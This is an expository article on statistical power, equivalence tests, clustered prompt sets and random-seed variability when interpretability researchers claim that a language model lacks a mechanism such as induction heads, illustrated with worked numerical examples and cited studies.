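# Statistical power, equivalence testing and random-seed variability in claims that a model lacks a mechanism

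## What it means to say a mechanism is absent

Mechanistic interpretability explains a neural network's behaviour by what happens inside the network. Most of its findings are about which part of a model does a particular job, but some are negative. For a negative finding, researchers test a model, usually a small one, find no sign of a mechanism that larger models have, and report that the model lacks it. Whether that conclusion is justified depends on how many prompts they tried, how small an effect those prompts could have revealed, and how many times the model was trained with different random seeds.

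In a hypothetical but typical case, a researcher suspects that one component of a language model with ten million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) helps the model continue repeated text. She writes 40 prompts that contain a repetition, runs each with the component working and with it switched off, and records the probability that the model assigns to the correct next word. Switching the component off lowers this probability by 2 percentage points on average, and the drop is not statistically significant. In a model a hundred times larger, the same experiment gives a significant drop of 5 points. She concludes that the mechanism appears only in larger models.

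A mechanism here means an identifiable part of a model's computation that produces a behaviour. In current language models, this part is often a set of attention heads. These models process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) that passes through a stack of layers, each containing several heads. For each token, a head compares that token's "query" with the "key" of every earlier token. The better the match, the more information the head moves from the earlier token to the current one.

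The best-known mechanism of this kind is the induction head, a head that continues a repeated sequence. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat ...", where induction heads raise the probability of "sat on the mat". They rely on a head in an earlier layer that copies into each token some information about the token before it, so that "sat" carries information about "cat". At the second "cat", the induction head attends to "sat" because of this information and makes "sat" more likely as the next word. Olsson and colleagues test for such heads on repeated strings of random tokens, which the model cannot continue by recalling memorised phrases.

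A training run starts from random weights and processes text in a random order, and a number called the seed determines both. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in a run. The recipe is everything the developer chooses apart from the seed (architecture, data, settings and training length).

### Four claims in one sentence

A researcher who writes that "the mechanism appears only in larger models" implies that the small model lacks it, but she could mean any of four claims of absence. These differ in their unit of replication, which is what she must sample repeatedly before the claim generalises.

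| Claim of absence | What it covers | Unit of replication |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Sample claim | No effect on these 40 prompts | The measurement: a rerun of the same prompts |
| (b) Checkpoint claim | No effect in this checkpoint on a whole class of prompts | The prompt |
| (c) Recipe claim | No such mechanism in the models that this recipe produces | The training run, one per seed |
| (d) Size claim | No such mechanism in models of ten million parameters | The recipe, with several runs of each |

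The sample claim needs hardly any statistics. A fixed model gives the same answer to the same prompt each time, unless the experiment itself draws something at random, so the researcher can calculate the average effect directly. That average is 2 points, so the sample claim is literally false in her data. When she writes "no effect", she is making a claim about prompts she did not test.

### What a non-significant result leaves open

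Her test addresses the checkpoint claim. The null hypothesis is that switching the component off has no average effect across all prompts of this kind. The p-value is the probability of getting an average at least as far from zero as hers if the null hypothesis is true, and by convention researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05. To compute p, she needs the standard error, which measures how much the average would vary from one set of 40 prompts to another. If the effects on single prompts have a standard deviation of 12 points, the standard error is 12/√40, or about 1.9 points. Her average is roughly one standard error from zero, so p is about 0.30.

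A confidence interval presents the same information more usefully. The 95% interval, roughly the average plus or minus two standard errors, contains every effect size that the test would not reject at the 5% level. Hers runs from −1.8 to 5.8 points, which includes both zero and 5, the effect in the large model. Her 40 prompts therefore cannot distinguish a small model without the mechanism from one that has it at the large model's full strength.

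Her comparison also fails to show that the two models differ. Suppose that the large model's figure comes from another 40 prompts with the same scatter. The two effects then differ by only 3 points, with a standard error of 2.7, and a test of that difference gives a p-value of about 0.27. The large model's effect has a p-value of about 0.01 and the small model's has one of 0.30, but comparing those p-values does not test whether the effects differ.

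Medical researchers were mistaking non-significant results for evidence of no effect long before interpretability existed. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, objected to calling a clinical trial "negative" when its result was merely not significant. One of their examples is a trial that compared two treatments for bleeding veins in 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested that it needed 1,800. If the difference that the doctors cared about had been real, the trial would have had a 5% chance of a significant result. The investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though the confidence interval allowed cure rates to differ by up to 20 percentage points. Another example is a set of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack, of which only five reached significance. Together the trials showed a 22%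 reduction in deaths, but doctors were slow to appreciate the treatment because so many of the individual trials were considered failures.

Nine years later, researchers were still not following this advice. *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence* (Altman and Bland, 2004) cites a trial report that called adenoid removal ineffective at preventing further ear infections, although its confidence interval was compatible with an 18% absolute reduction in risk.

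A claim that a mechanism is absent is about the model, not just about an experiment that failed to detect it. Nobody can show that an effect is exactly zero, but a researcher can narrow the confidence interval until it contains only effects too small to matter. An equivalence test formalizes this step. Before running the experiment, she can also calculate the power of her prompt set, which is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size.

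### Why evidence for one claim does not carry over to the next

Testing more prompts narrows the interval and is the proper way to move from a claim about the sample to a claim about the checkpoint. Full access to the weights does not remove the need for sampling. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) points out that there are too many prompts to enumerate, so researchers can measure even a fully observed model only on finite samples. Researchers also need to state the class of prompts, because forty repeated English sentences are weak evidence about repeated computer code.

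Adding prompts solves only part of the problem, because the researcher switched off only one component. If the small model spreads the job over six heads, or if a spare head takes over when one stops working, she will see little change however many prompts she adds. Under the rule in *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a paper on claims about how language models explain their own answers, such a negative result supports only "not established". The result covers this intervention, at this site in the model, on this output measure, at this strength, and leaves every other pathway untested.

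Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that if researchers erase a piece of information from a model's internal state and its performance doesn't change, the model may still have used that information, since redundant pathways may preserve the behaviour. They also want researchers to report what their search covered. Researchers who examined only the top 10% of components by influence on the output can report that they found no deception circuit among those components, but not that none exists. Testing the wrong component on ten thousand prompts can give a very precise estimate of zero effect even if the mechanism exists elsewhere. A positive control, a case where the effect is known to exist, guards against some of these errors.

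Even if she establishes the checkpoint claim, she has only one observation of the recipe, however many prompts she used. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish the "artifact", the particular model that an experiment tests, from the "procedure" that produced it, and note that conclusions about the first may not hold for the second. To let others study the procedure, they released 25 versions of BERT, an older Google language model, with different initial weights and data orders.

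The random seed matters much more in some training setups than in others. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, trained networks from 40 seeds on each of several tasks. On modular addition (addition that wraps round at a fixed number, like hours on a clock), some runs converged thousands of epochs (passes through the training data) before others. On a standard image-classification task, all 40 runs followed nearly the same course. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to architecture and training settings rather than the tasks, because stabilising the training made the arithmetic runs more alike, and removing stabilising parts from the image network made its runs diverge. A single run doesn't show how much results vary across seeds. Under some training settings, a mechanism forms in some runs and never in others, so whether a researcher finds it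 in one checkpoint depends on the seed.

Even where every run forms the mechanism, a single checkpoint can mislead. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, studied heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, using nine seeds at each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of openly released models. The heads consistently emerged at around 1,000 training steps, with the expected onset between 512 and 2,000, but their location varied. In the smallest model they tended to appear in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. These results concern only the attention pattern, because Trott did not test what the heads contribute to the model's predictions. A researcher who learned the location from one run and checked only that layer in the next could wrongly report that the heads were absent. So could one who used a checkpoint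 from step 500, before the heads had formed. A claim about a training recipe therefore has to state the length of training. A late checkpoint can also mislead, since Barez and colleagues describe work on synthetic data in which the ability to learn from the prompt arises and then fades while the training loss is still falling.

Researchers are most casual when they move from a claim about a training recipe to a claim about model size. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) compares a model of 85.9 million parameters with one of 0.53 million on a task built on the abstract patterns ABA and ABB, with a vocabulary of 50. It measures the symbolic mechanism by a "flip rate". When its accuracy converged, the smaller model already had a flip rate of 96.2%. The larger model's flip rate was 0% when its own accuracy converged, and did not rise until about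 6.5 times as far into training. Anyone comparing the two models at those checkpoints would have concluded that the mechanism appears only in smaller models, the opposite of the usual conclusion. The delay also depends on the data, since at vocabularies of 500 or more the flip rate rises together with accuracy.

*Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) examines three kinds of circuit in six public models and finds that the design of the attention layers determines a circuit's shape more reliably than parameter count does. In models with grouped-query attention, where several heads share part of their computation, circuits concentrate in one or two heads and break cleanly when researchers remove those heads. In models of comparable size with ordinary multi-head attention, circuits are diffuse and hard to break this way. The six models differ in much besides their attention layers, so attention design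 may not be the cause. Still, an experiment that switches off one head at a time could lead to opposite conclusions about two models of the same size. A claim that ties a mechanism to model size therefore needs tests on several recipes, with several runs of each.

Universal claims of absence are also easier to refute than to confirm. One ten-million-parameter model with the mechanism refutes the size claim, whatever training recipe produced it, but the claim stays open however many models without it the researcher finds. If her mechanism is an induction head, the claim has probably already been refuted, because Olsson and colleagues report that language models of every size with more than one layer go through the abrupt early phase in which these heads form.

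That proviso covers the only case in which no sampling is needed. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains why. In a sequence A, B, ..., A, the token B and the second A at first share no information, so one layer has to bring A's identity to B before another can use it, and a single layer cannot do both. This holds for every possible setting of the weights, so extra seeds would add no evidence. Because the limit comes from depth, a one-layer model will lack induction heads however many parameters it has.

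### When other training runs are irrelevant

There is a serious argument that training a model several times is often a waste of money. A regulator who wants to know whether a deployed model contains a mechanism for deceiving its users cares about that model, not about models trained from other seeds that never reach a user. If the deployed model lacked the mechanism, it would be no worse because nine out of ten of the others had it, and if the deployed model had the mechanism, its absence from all ten others would not make that acceptable.

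For the sample claim and the checkpoint claim this is simply right. Trott, who considers a version of the objection, grants that if interpretability is the study of individual models, then generalisation across models is not a concern. The regulator should spend the budget on more prompts, more components and more kinds of intervention. Other runs can at most suggest where to look. (If the audit relies on a tool that itself needs training, the tool's seed still matters, and Barez and colleagues advise repeating the analysis across several.)

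The recipe claim and the size claim cover models that nobody has examined, including some that do not exist yet. It is easy to make either claim in a safety argument without meaning to. "Models this small lack the mechanism, so developers need not monitor them" is a size claim. "We retrained the model by the same recipe, so last year's audit stands" is a recipe claim based on one audited model. Trott's own reply to the objection is that most interpretability research does aim at general findings. He quotes an earlier essay, according to which researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models "and hope they stop changing every year" if mechanisms did not generalise.

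Trott concedes that developers rarely release more than one seed, and points to exceptions such as Pythia and OLMo 2. But a shortage of training runs justifies only a narrower claim. With one checkpoint and 40 prompts, the researcher can defend the claim that switching off this component, in this model and on prompts like hers, has an effect somewhere between raising the right word's probability by 1.8 points and lowering it by 5.8 points.

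## Statistical power and small prompt sets

The researcher with 40 prompts could have calculated her experiment's power in advance, meaning the probability of a significant result when an effect of a stated size exists. Power depends on the size of the effect. With a standard error of 1.9 points, her experiment has about 75% power to detect a drop of 5 points and about 18% power to detect a drop of 2.

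Researchers usually summarize this as the minimum detectable effect, the smallest effect that a design detects with a stated power, usually 80%. An estimate is significant at the two-sided 5% level when it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates from repeated experiments form a bell curve around the true effect, and 80% of them lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below it. For 80% power, the true effect must therefore lie 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors from zero. For her 40 prompts that is 5.3 points, slightly more than the 5 points she measured in the large model. Her design had a one-in-four chance of missing a 5-point effect.

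A null result can leave open effects larger than the minimum detectable effect. An estimate just under 1.96 standard errors is not significant, yet its 95% interval extends to about 3.9 standard errors, which for her would be 7.4 points. Power describes a design before the data are collected, so she needs the confidence interval to see which effects her data exclude.

### How many prompts a given effect takes

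Experiments that score each answer as right or wrong need far more prompts than most people expect. Suppose a model answers about half of its prompts correctly, and a researcher compares two conditions with 50 different prompts in each. A right-or-wrong score with a 50% success rate has a variance of 0.25, so the standard error of the difference in accuracy is √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50), or 10 percentage points. The minimum detectable effect is 28 points. Detecting a gap of 5 points would take about 1,570 prompts in each condition, because the number of prompts needed grows with the inverse square of the effect. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), a study of how far models flatter users through different interfaces, reports a sample-size calculation that required 796 observations per condition to distinguish a rate of 50% from one of 57%.

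A researcher who switches a component off can do better than this, because she can run the same prompts in both conditions. Some prompts are hard for the model whether or not the component is working, and that difficulty cancels when she subtracts one score from the other. If switching the component off changes the outcome on only one prompt in ten, she can detect a 5-point gap with about 300 prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general formula for a paired comparison of two models:

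n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here δ is the effect to detect, and ω² is the variance across questions of the difference between the two models' expected scores. The σ² terms are the noise from sampling each model's answers, and K is the number of answers sampled per question. With plausible values and no sampling noise, detecting a 3-point gap requires 969 questions, so Miller concludes that new evaluations should contain at least 1,000.

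The formula also shows that repeated sampling only partly makes up for a small question set. In Miller's example with 198 questions, raising the number of sampled answers per question, K, from 1 to 10 lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Unlimited sampling would lower it only to about 6.6, because the remaining error comes from differences between questions, which ω² measures, and only adding questions reduces that error. Most experiments on internal components avoid sampling noise because the researcher can read off the probability that the model gives to the correct next word. Miller calculates that when question difficulty is spread evenly, this cuts the variance of a model's average score by two-thirds compared with grading one sampled answer per question.

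Nobody knows these variances before the experiment. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends estimating the required sample from a small pilot and then adding a margin, because the pilot's variance estimate is uncertain.

Searching through many components also reduces power. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that interpretability researchers often study, has 144 attention heads. If a researcher tests each one at the 5% level, about seven will look significant by chance. The simplest correction divides the 5% by 144, which raises the minimum detectable effect from 2.8 to 4.4 standard errors. With 40 prompts and the scatter in the running example, the minimum detectable effect is then 8.4 points. Finding no significant effect in a test of all 144 heads is therefore weaker evidence about any one head than finding none in a test of that head alone.

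### Underpowered experiments in language research

Language-processing researchers neglected statistical power for a long time. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) estimated it for comparisons on GLUE, a collection of language tasks used to rank models. On a task with 147 test examples, the minimum detectable improvement over the best existing model was about 5.3 percentage points, but papers that claimed a new record reported an average improvement of 1.7 points. On a task with 1,725 test sentence pairs, the minimum detectable improvement was 1.6 points and the average reported improvement was 0.6. Card and colleagues predicted that only 46% of the comparisons they collected from 14 papers had adequate power. Most of those papers reported no significance test on the test set, so this estimate relies on a regression from other published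 results.

Studies that asked people to rate a model's output were no better. In 41 papers from one 2019 conference, 69% of the experiments used 100 or fewer items. The most common design had three raters for each of 100 items, and under typical conditions it had too little power to detect differences between models smaller than about a fifth of the rating scale.

Low power also exaggerates the effects that reach significance. With 40 prompts and a standard error of 1.9 points, an estimate has to exceed 3.7 points to be significant. If the true effect in the large model is 3 points, the estimate will be significant about 35% of the time, and the significant estimates will average 5 points. Card and colleagues warn of this exaggeration in general. In the running example, the large model's 5 points, which the researcher took as the full strength of the mechanism, may be too high. If so, an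 experiment planned to detect 5 points will be too small to detect the real effect reliably.

Later work on benchmarks suggests that the habit has persisted. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, found that researchers rarely performed statistical tests. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that only 16% of the 445 articles reviewed, which date from 2018 to 2024, used uncertainty estimates or tests to compare results. Recent guidance tends to offer methods rather than a fixed sample size. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, uses mixed models, which split the variation in scores into its sources. *evalci* (2026), a software library, calculates how many test items a researcher needs for 80% power.

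A null result is much more useful when the paper reports the smallest effect it could have detected. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), which tests how language models' stored memories drift from one model to another, found that one processing step changed a score by a non-significant 0.009. With 172 observations, the smallest detectable change was about 0.033, so detecting a change of 0.009 would take 10 to 15 times as much data. The paper concludes that its result is at least as consistent with a small real effect as with no effect.

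The same arithmetic applies when the observations are models. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of −0.16 across six models, with a confidence interval from −0.85 to 0.70. The paper calls this inconclusive and calculates that detecting a correlation of 0.50 would take about 29 models. It recommends that future work evaluate at least 15 to 20 models, but 20 would be enough to detect only a correlation of about 0.59 or more. Claims that a mechanism grows with model size have the same problem, because each model contributes only one data point.

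If a researcher did not calculate power in advance, Card and colleagues advise against calculating it afterwards from the effect she observed. For a given test and significance threshold, the p-value determines this power. A result with p = 0.05 always has about 50% power and one with p = 0.30 has about 18%, so every null result looks underpowered. Calculating power after the experiment makes sense if the effect size comes from somewhere else. In *NLPStatTest*, a toolkit for comparing language systems, Zhu, Mak and colleagues (2020) suggest taking it from earlier studies. They also point out that a large enough dataset makes even a trivial difference significant, so a researcher has to decide separately what size of effect would matter.

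### When nothing succeeds

If a small model fails all 20 prompts that require a certain skill, the usual formula for the standard error of a proportion, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives zero. Taken literally, this would mean that 20 failures prove the model can never succeed.

The proper calculation finds the highest true success rate at which 20 failures in a row would not be too surprising. If the rate is p and the prompts are independent, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). At any higher rate, the model would fail all n prompts less than 5% of the time. For large n the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximation is the "rule of three", which Hanley and Lippman-Hand discussed in 1983.

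| Result | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 0 of 59 | 4.95% | 5.1% |
| 0 of 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 0 of 299 | 0.997% | 1.0% |

These are one-sided bounds. Software that prints a two-sided 95% interval gives a higher upper bound, about 17% for 0 of 20, because it leaves only 2.5% in the upper tail. The same formula applies when every training run fails to form a mechanism, with each run counted as one trial.

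Whether a bound of 14% is low enough depends on the claim. It might be low enough for a claim that a model cannot reliably continue repeated text. It is too high for a claim that a model never deceives its users, because a model that did so in 10% of conversations would still show no deception on a 20-prompt test 12% of the time.

The long dispute over "emergent abilities" is partly about mistaking a zero count for a missing ability. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, defined these as abilities that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of the sharp jumps come from how researchers measure, mainly from the metric they choose. If a model must get every digit of a five-digit answer right, and gets each digit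 right with probability p, its accuracy is roughly p⁵. As models get larger, this accuracy stays near zero and then climbs steeply, even when p improves steadily.

Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that the smallest nonzero accuracy a test of n questions can measure is 1/n. A model that gets each digit right 30% of the time answers about 0.24% of five-digit questions correctly. On 100 questions, it has a 78% chance of scoring zero, and it would need about 1,230 questions for a 95% chance of at least one correct answer. Schaeffer and colleagues generated extra test questions for two arithmetic tasks and gave them to the GPT-3 family, whose smallest model had 350 million parameters. With more questions, every model scored above chance, and accuracy rose smoothly with size.

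The dispute is unresolved. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei continued to defend the idea, maintaining that such abilities are widespread and not easily predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. The point about test sets is better supported than the general claim because it follows from arithmetic. A score of zero on 100 questions is consistent with a success rate of up to 3%, regardless of whether emergence is real. The general claim rests on tests of particular tasks and model families, and it does not cover absences that follow from a model's structure, such as the lack of induction heads in one-layer models.

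### Prompts that resemble one another

These calculations assume independent prompts, but interpretability researchers often generate theirs from templates. A researcher might write 20 sentence patterns and fill each with 10 different names, which gives 200 prompts. The 10 prompts made from one pattern form a prompt cluster. If the model handles a pattern badly, it will probably handle most of the prompts in that cluster badly, so the later ones add little information.

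The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures how alike the results within a cluster are. It is 0 when two fillings of one template are no more alike than two prompts from different templates, and 1 when all fillings of a template give the same result. Because results in a cluster share a portion ρ of their variance, the variance of the average of m results from one cluster is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if they were independent. This factor is called the design effect. With 10 fillings and ρ = 0.5 it is 5.5, so the 200 prompts give only as much information as 200/5.5, or about 36, independent ones.

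In the running example, 200 independent prompts would reduce the minimum detectable effect to 2.4 points. If the 200 prompts came from 20 templates, it would be 5.6 points, slightly larger than with her original 40 prompts. With 100 fillings per template, she would have 2,000 prompts equivalent to only about 40 independent ones, and adding more fillings could never raise that number above 40. Using 200 templates with one filling each would give her 200 independent prompts.

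A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. Miller compared standard errors with and without an adjustment for clusters, using Anthropic's models on public benchmarks. On DROP, a reading test whose 9,622 questions refer to 588 passages, the adjusted standard error was about three times the unadjusted one. Those questions give only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones, which corresponds to a ρ of roughly 0.5. On a mathematics test that repeats 250 questions in ten languages, the ratio was 1.9, implying a ρ of roughly 0.3. On another reading test it was only 1.1, so the effect of clustering varies widely between prompt sets.

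Prompts can also share an error from the measuring instrument. Many studies use a second language model to grade the first one's answers, and any bias in the grader affects every score. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, examined cases where researchers ignored the choice of grader and the wording of its instructions. In his safety and ideology applications, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, which is equivalent to overcounting the independent observations by a factor of 4.5 to 11. The underestimate gets worse with more data.

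Researchers can allow for clusters with a version of the bootstrap. In the basic bootstrap, they draw prompts at random from the original set, putting each one back after drawing it, until the new set is as large as the original. They recalculate the result on the new set, then repeat this hundreds or thousands of times. The spread of the recalculated results estimates how much the result would vary between real samples. If prompts come in clusters, researchers have to draw whole clusters instead. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because each of its questions has several paraphrases.

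Neither remedy works well with few clusters. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that clustered and cluster-bootstrap standard errors are both too small when there are few clusters, and that evaluation sets often draw on only 2 to 10 sources. It also cites simulations showing that pilot studies are usually too small to estimate ρ precisely. When every result is a failure, the data contain no information about ρ, so the cautious choice is to treat each template as a single trial. Zero successes on 200 prompts from 20 templates is then consistent with a success rate of up to 14%, instead of 1.5%.

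### How circuits change with the prompts

A circuit is a small part of a model's network that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour. It is usually made up of edges, the connections that carry the output of one component, such as an attention head, into another. To measure an edge's effect on a prompt, researchers run the model on that prompt and on an altered version that calls for a different answer. They then rerun the original prompt with only that edge carrying its value from the altered one, and record how much the output changes. They average these effects over many prompts, keep the edges that pass a cut-off and call the result the circuit. A claim that a component plays no part in a behaviour often means that this procedure left it out of the circuit.

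*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) tested how much circuits depend on the prompts. It used GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and a version of Llama-3.2-1B further trained to follow instructions, on three tasks. In indirect object identification, the model must complete a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom left the shop, Tom gave the keys to" with "Anna". In subject-verb agreement, it must choose a singular or plural verb, and in Greater-Than, it must predict a year later than the one in the prompt.

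They first calculated exact edge effects on the indirect-object and Greater-Than tasks, which was computationally feasible only for GPT-2 small. An edge's effect varied widely between prompts, with a standard deviation often about half the mean. Most researchers use a faster approximation, edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect from the model's gradients (how sensitive the output is to small changes inside the network). With this method, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

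Méloux and colleagues then drew 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts and searched for a circuit in each, using a refined version of the approximation. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. They also measured circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the whole model.

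| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.67 (11%) | 0.39 (66%) | 0.34 (69%) |
| Subject-verb agreement | 1.00 (8%) | 0.66 (80%) | 0.69 (75%) |
| Greater-Than | not reported | 0.42 (21%) | 0.33 (21%) |

Each cell gives the mean overlap between bootstrap circuits, with the circuit error in brackets. Méloux and colleagues report an overall mean overlap of 0.561, which includes a perfect score for GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement, where the circuit is a single edge. The other seven combinations average 0.50. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its overlap reaches 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples, and only the one-edge circuit does.

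The Llama figures need some caution because the Llama circuits disagreed with the full model on at least two-thirds of the prompts in the indirect-object and agreement tasks, making them poor explanations regardless of their stability. The indirect-object result for GPT-2 small is stronger evidence of instability, because those circuits reproduced the model's answer 89% of the time but shared only about two-thirds of their edges.

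Other ways of varying the prompts gave higher overlap, with a mean of 0.79 for freshly generated datasets and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. However, the circuit error for Llama-3.2-1B on the indirect-object task also fell from 66% with bootstrap samples to 15% with fresh datasets. Such a large fall suggests that the two experiments differed in more than how the prompts were drawn. The bootstrap figures are therefore the pessimistic end of the range.

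The choice of method mattered at least as much as the choice of prompts. For the instruction-following Llama model on Greater-Than, two search settings produced circuits of 28 and 10 edges that shared only three edges (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Their circuit errors were almost equal, at 19% and 20%. A researcher could have published either circuit, and the choice would have changed which components were reported as absent.

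### Why a component may be missing from a circuit

When Méloux and colleagues varied the prompts and the method together for GPT-2 small on Greater-Than, they obtained 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, 94 appeared in at least 30% of them, and seven appeared in more than 80%. If an edge never appears in 330 searches, that is reasonably good evidence that these methods will not select it. But an edge that appears in a third of the searches is missing from most of them, so a researcher who ran only one could easily report that it plays no role. The seven frequent edges also suggest that the circuit may have a stable core and a changing periphery. Méloux and colleagues raise this possibility because their overlap measure counts every edge equally.

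A handful of prompts is enough to show that an edge's average effect is not zero, even if the standard deviation across prompts is half the mean. It is harder to tell reliably whether the effect clears a cut-off, because a cut-off turns small differences in the averages into a yes or a no. Suppose that an edge has a true average effect of 1.00, a standard deviation of 0.50, and a cut-off of 0.95 to clear. In a sample of 40 prompts, its average will fall below the cut-off about 26% of the time. With 400 prompts, this happens about 2% of the time. An edge reported as "not in the circuit" can therefore have a large and easily detectable effect that was slightly smaller than the effects of its neighbours.

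A claim of absence should report the component's estimated effect and confidence interval, not only its exclusion from a circuit. A researcher who still uses a circuit can report how often the component appeared across bootstrap samples and reasonable settings of the method. Méloux and colleagues similarly recommend publishing the overlap between bootstrap circuits and disclosing any mechanism that appears only under particular settings.

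A small average effect can also hide large, opposite effects on different prompts. In the running example, switching the component off lowers the probability of the correct word by 2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 12. The figures would be the same if switching it off lowered the probability by 14 points on half of the prompts and raised it by 10 points on the other half. This might happen if the component helps the model continue repeated names but hinders it on repeated numbers. If the researcher looked only at the average, testing more prompts from the same mixture would make her more certain that the effect is small, and she would still miss both large effects.

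Her data already contain a warning. The model is fixed, so a component that does nothing on a prompt would leave the probability for that prompt unchanged, and a component that does nothing on any prompt would give a standard deviation of zero. A standard deviation of 12 points means that switching it off changes many individual predictions a great deal. (This is not proof of a function, since switching off almost any component disturbs a model somewhat.)

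Replacing the mean with the median creates a different problem, because the median can miss a large effect that occurs on only a minority of prompts. A component that raises the probability by 50 percentage points on a tenth of the prompts and does nothing on the rest has a mean effect of 5 points and a median effect of zero. Méloux and colleagues varied the choice between mean and median, among other settings.

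To address this, the researcher can plot the effect on each prompt and separately test each kind of prompt that she had reason to distinguish in advance. Separate tests have less power. If she splits her 40 prompts into two kinds of 20, and the scatter within each kind is as large as before, the minimum detectable effect for each rises to 7.5 points.

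## Equivalence tests and how to choose the bound

A researcher with a non-significant result can read from the confidence interval which effects her data exclude. To claim that a mechanism is absent, she also has to decide how small an effect must be to be negligible. In an equivalence test, she sets this threshold, the equivalence bound δ, before collecting data, and then tests whether the effect lies between −δ and +δ.

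Equivalence testing comes from drug regulation, where a manufacturer may have to show that a new formulation delivers about as much of a drug into the blood as an existing one. Schuirmann (1987) examined the version that most researchers now use, the two one-sided tests (TOST), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) is a guide to TOST for psychologists. In *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) recommend it to researchers who still report non-significant results as "no effect".

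### The two one-sided tests

In an ordinary significance test, the researcher tries to reject the hypothesis that the effect is zero. In an equivalence test she tries to reject the hypothesis that the effect is large, so a small or noisy experiment now works against her. An effect can be large in either direction, which gives two null hypotheses about the true average effect θ:

- θ ≤ −δ: switching the component off raises the probability of the correct word by δ or more.
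- θ ≥ +δ: switching the component off lowers that probability by δ or more.

From the average effect in her sample, d, and its standard error, SE, she calculates a statistic for each:

t_L = (d + δ) / SE  and  t_U = (d − δ) / SE

She rejects θ ≤ −δ if t_L is above about 1.65, and θ ≥ +δ if t_U is below about −1.65. Each is a one-sided test at the 5% level. She can claim equivalence only if she rejects both, so the overall p-value is the larger of the two.

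Suppose the researcher with 40 prompts sets δ at 2.5 points, half the effect she measured in the large model. Her average drop was 2 points, with a standard error of 1.9. This makes t_L about 2.4 (p = 0.01), so she can rule out a rise of 2.5 points or more. But t_U is −0.26 (p = 0.40), so she cannot rule out a drop that large, and the equivalence test fails.

Running two tests at 5% each keeps the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence at or below 5%, not 10%. The true effect cannot be both below −δ and above +δ, so at most one of the two null hypotheses is true. Wrongly declaring equivalence requires rejecting that true hypothesis, and the test of it has an error rate of at most 5%.

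Both tests reject exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −δ and +δ, so checking the interval gives the same answer. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test leaves 5% in its own tail. Here it runs from −1.2 to 5.2 points, so its upper end is well past the bound of 2.5.

### Four possible verdicts

A researcher can run the equivalence test in addition to the ordinary test for a difference, on the same data. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* points out that both tests, either one alone, or neither can reject. The table shows these four combinations for a bound of 2.5 points. The first three rows are hypothetical results from 900 prompts, with the same 12-point scatter as before.

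| Prompts | Average drop | 95% interval | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 4.0 | 3.2 to 4.8 | 3.3 to 4.7 | Different from zero |
| 900 | 0.3 | −0.5 to 1.1 | −0.4 to 1.0 | Equivalent to zero |
| 900 | 1.5 | 0.7 to 2.3 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Both |
| 40 | 2.0 | −1.8 to 5.8 | −1.2 to 5.2 | Undecided |

"Both" means that the effect is real and smaller than the bound. A researcher who gets this result can write that the component contributes less than 2.5 points, but not that it does nothing.

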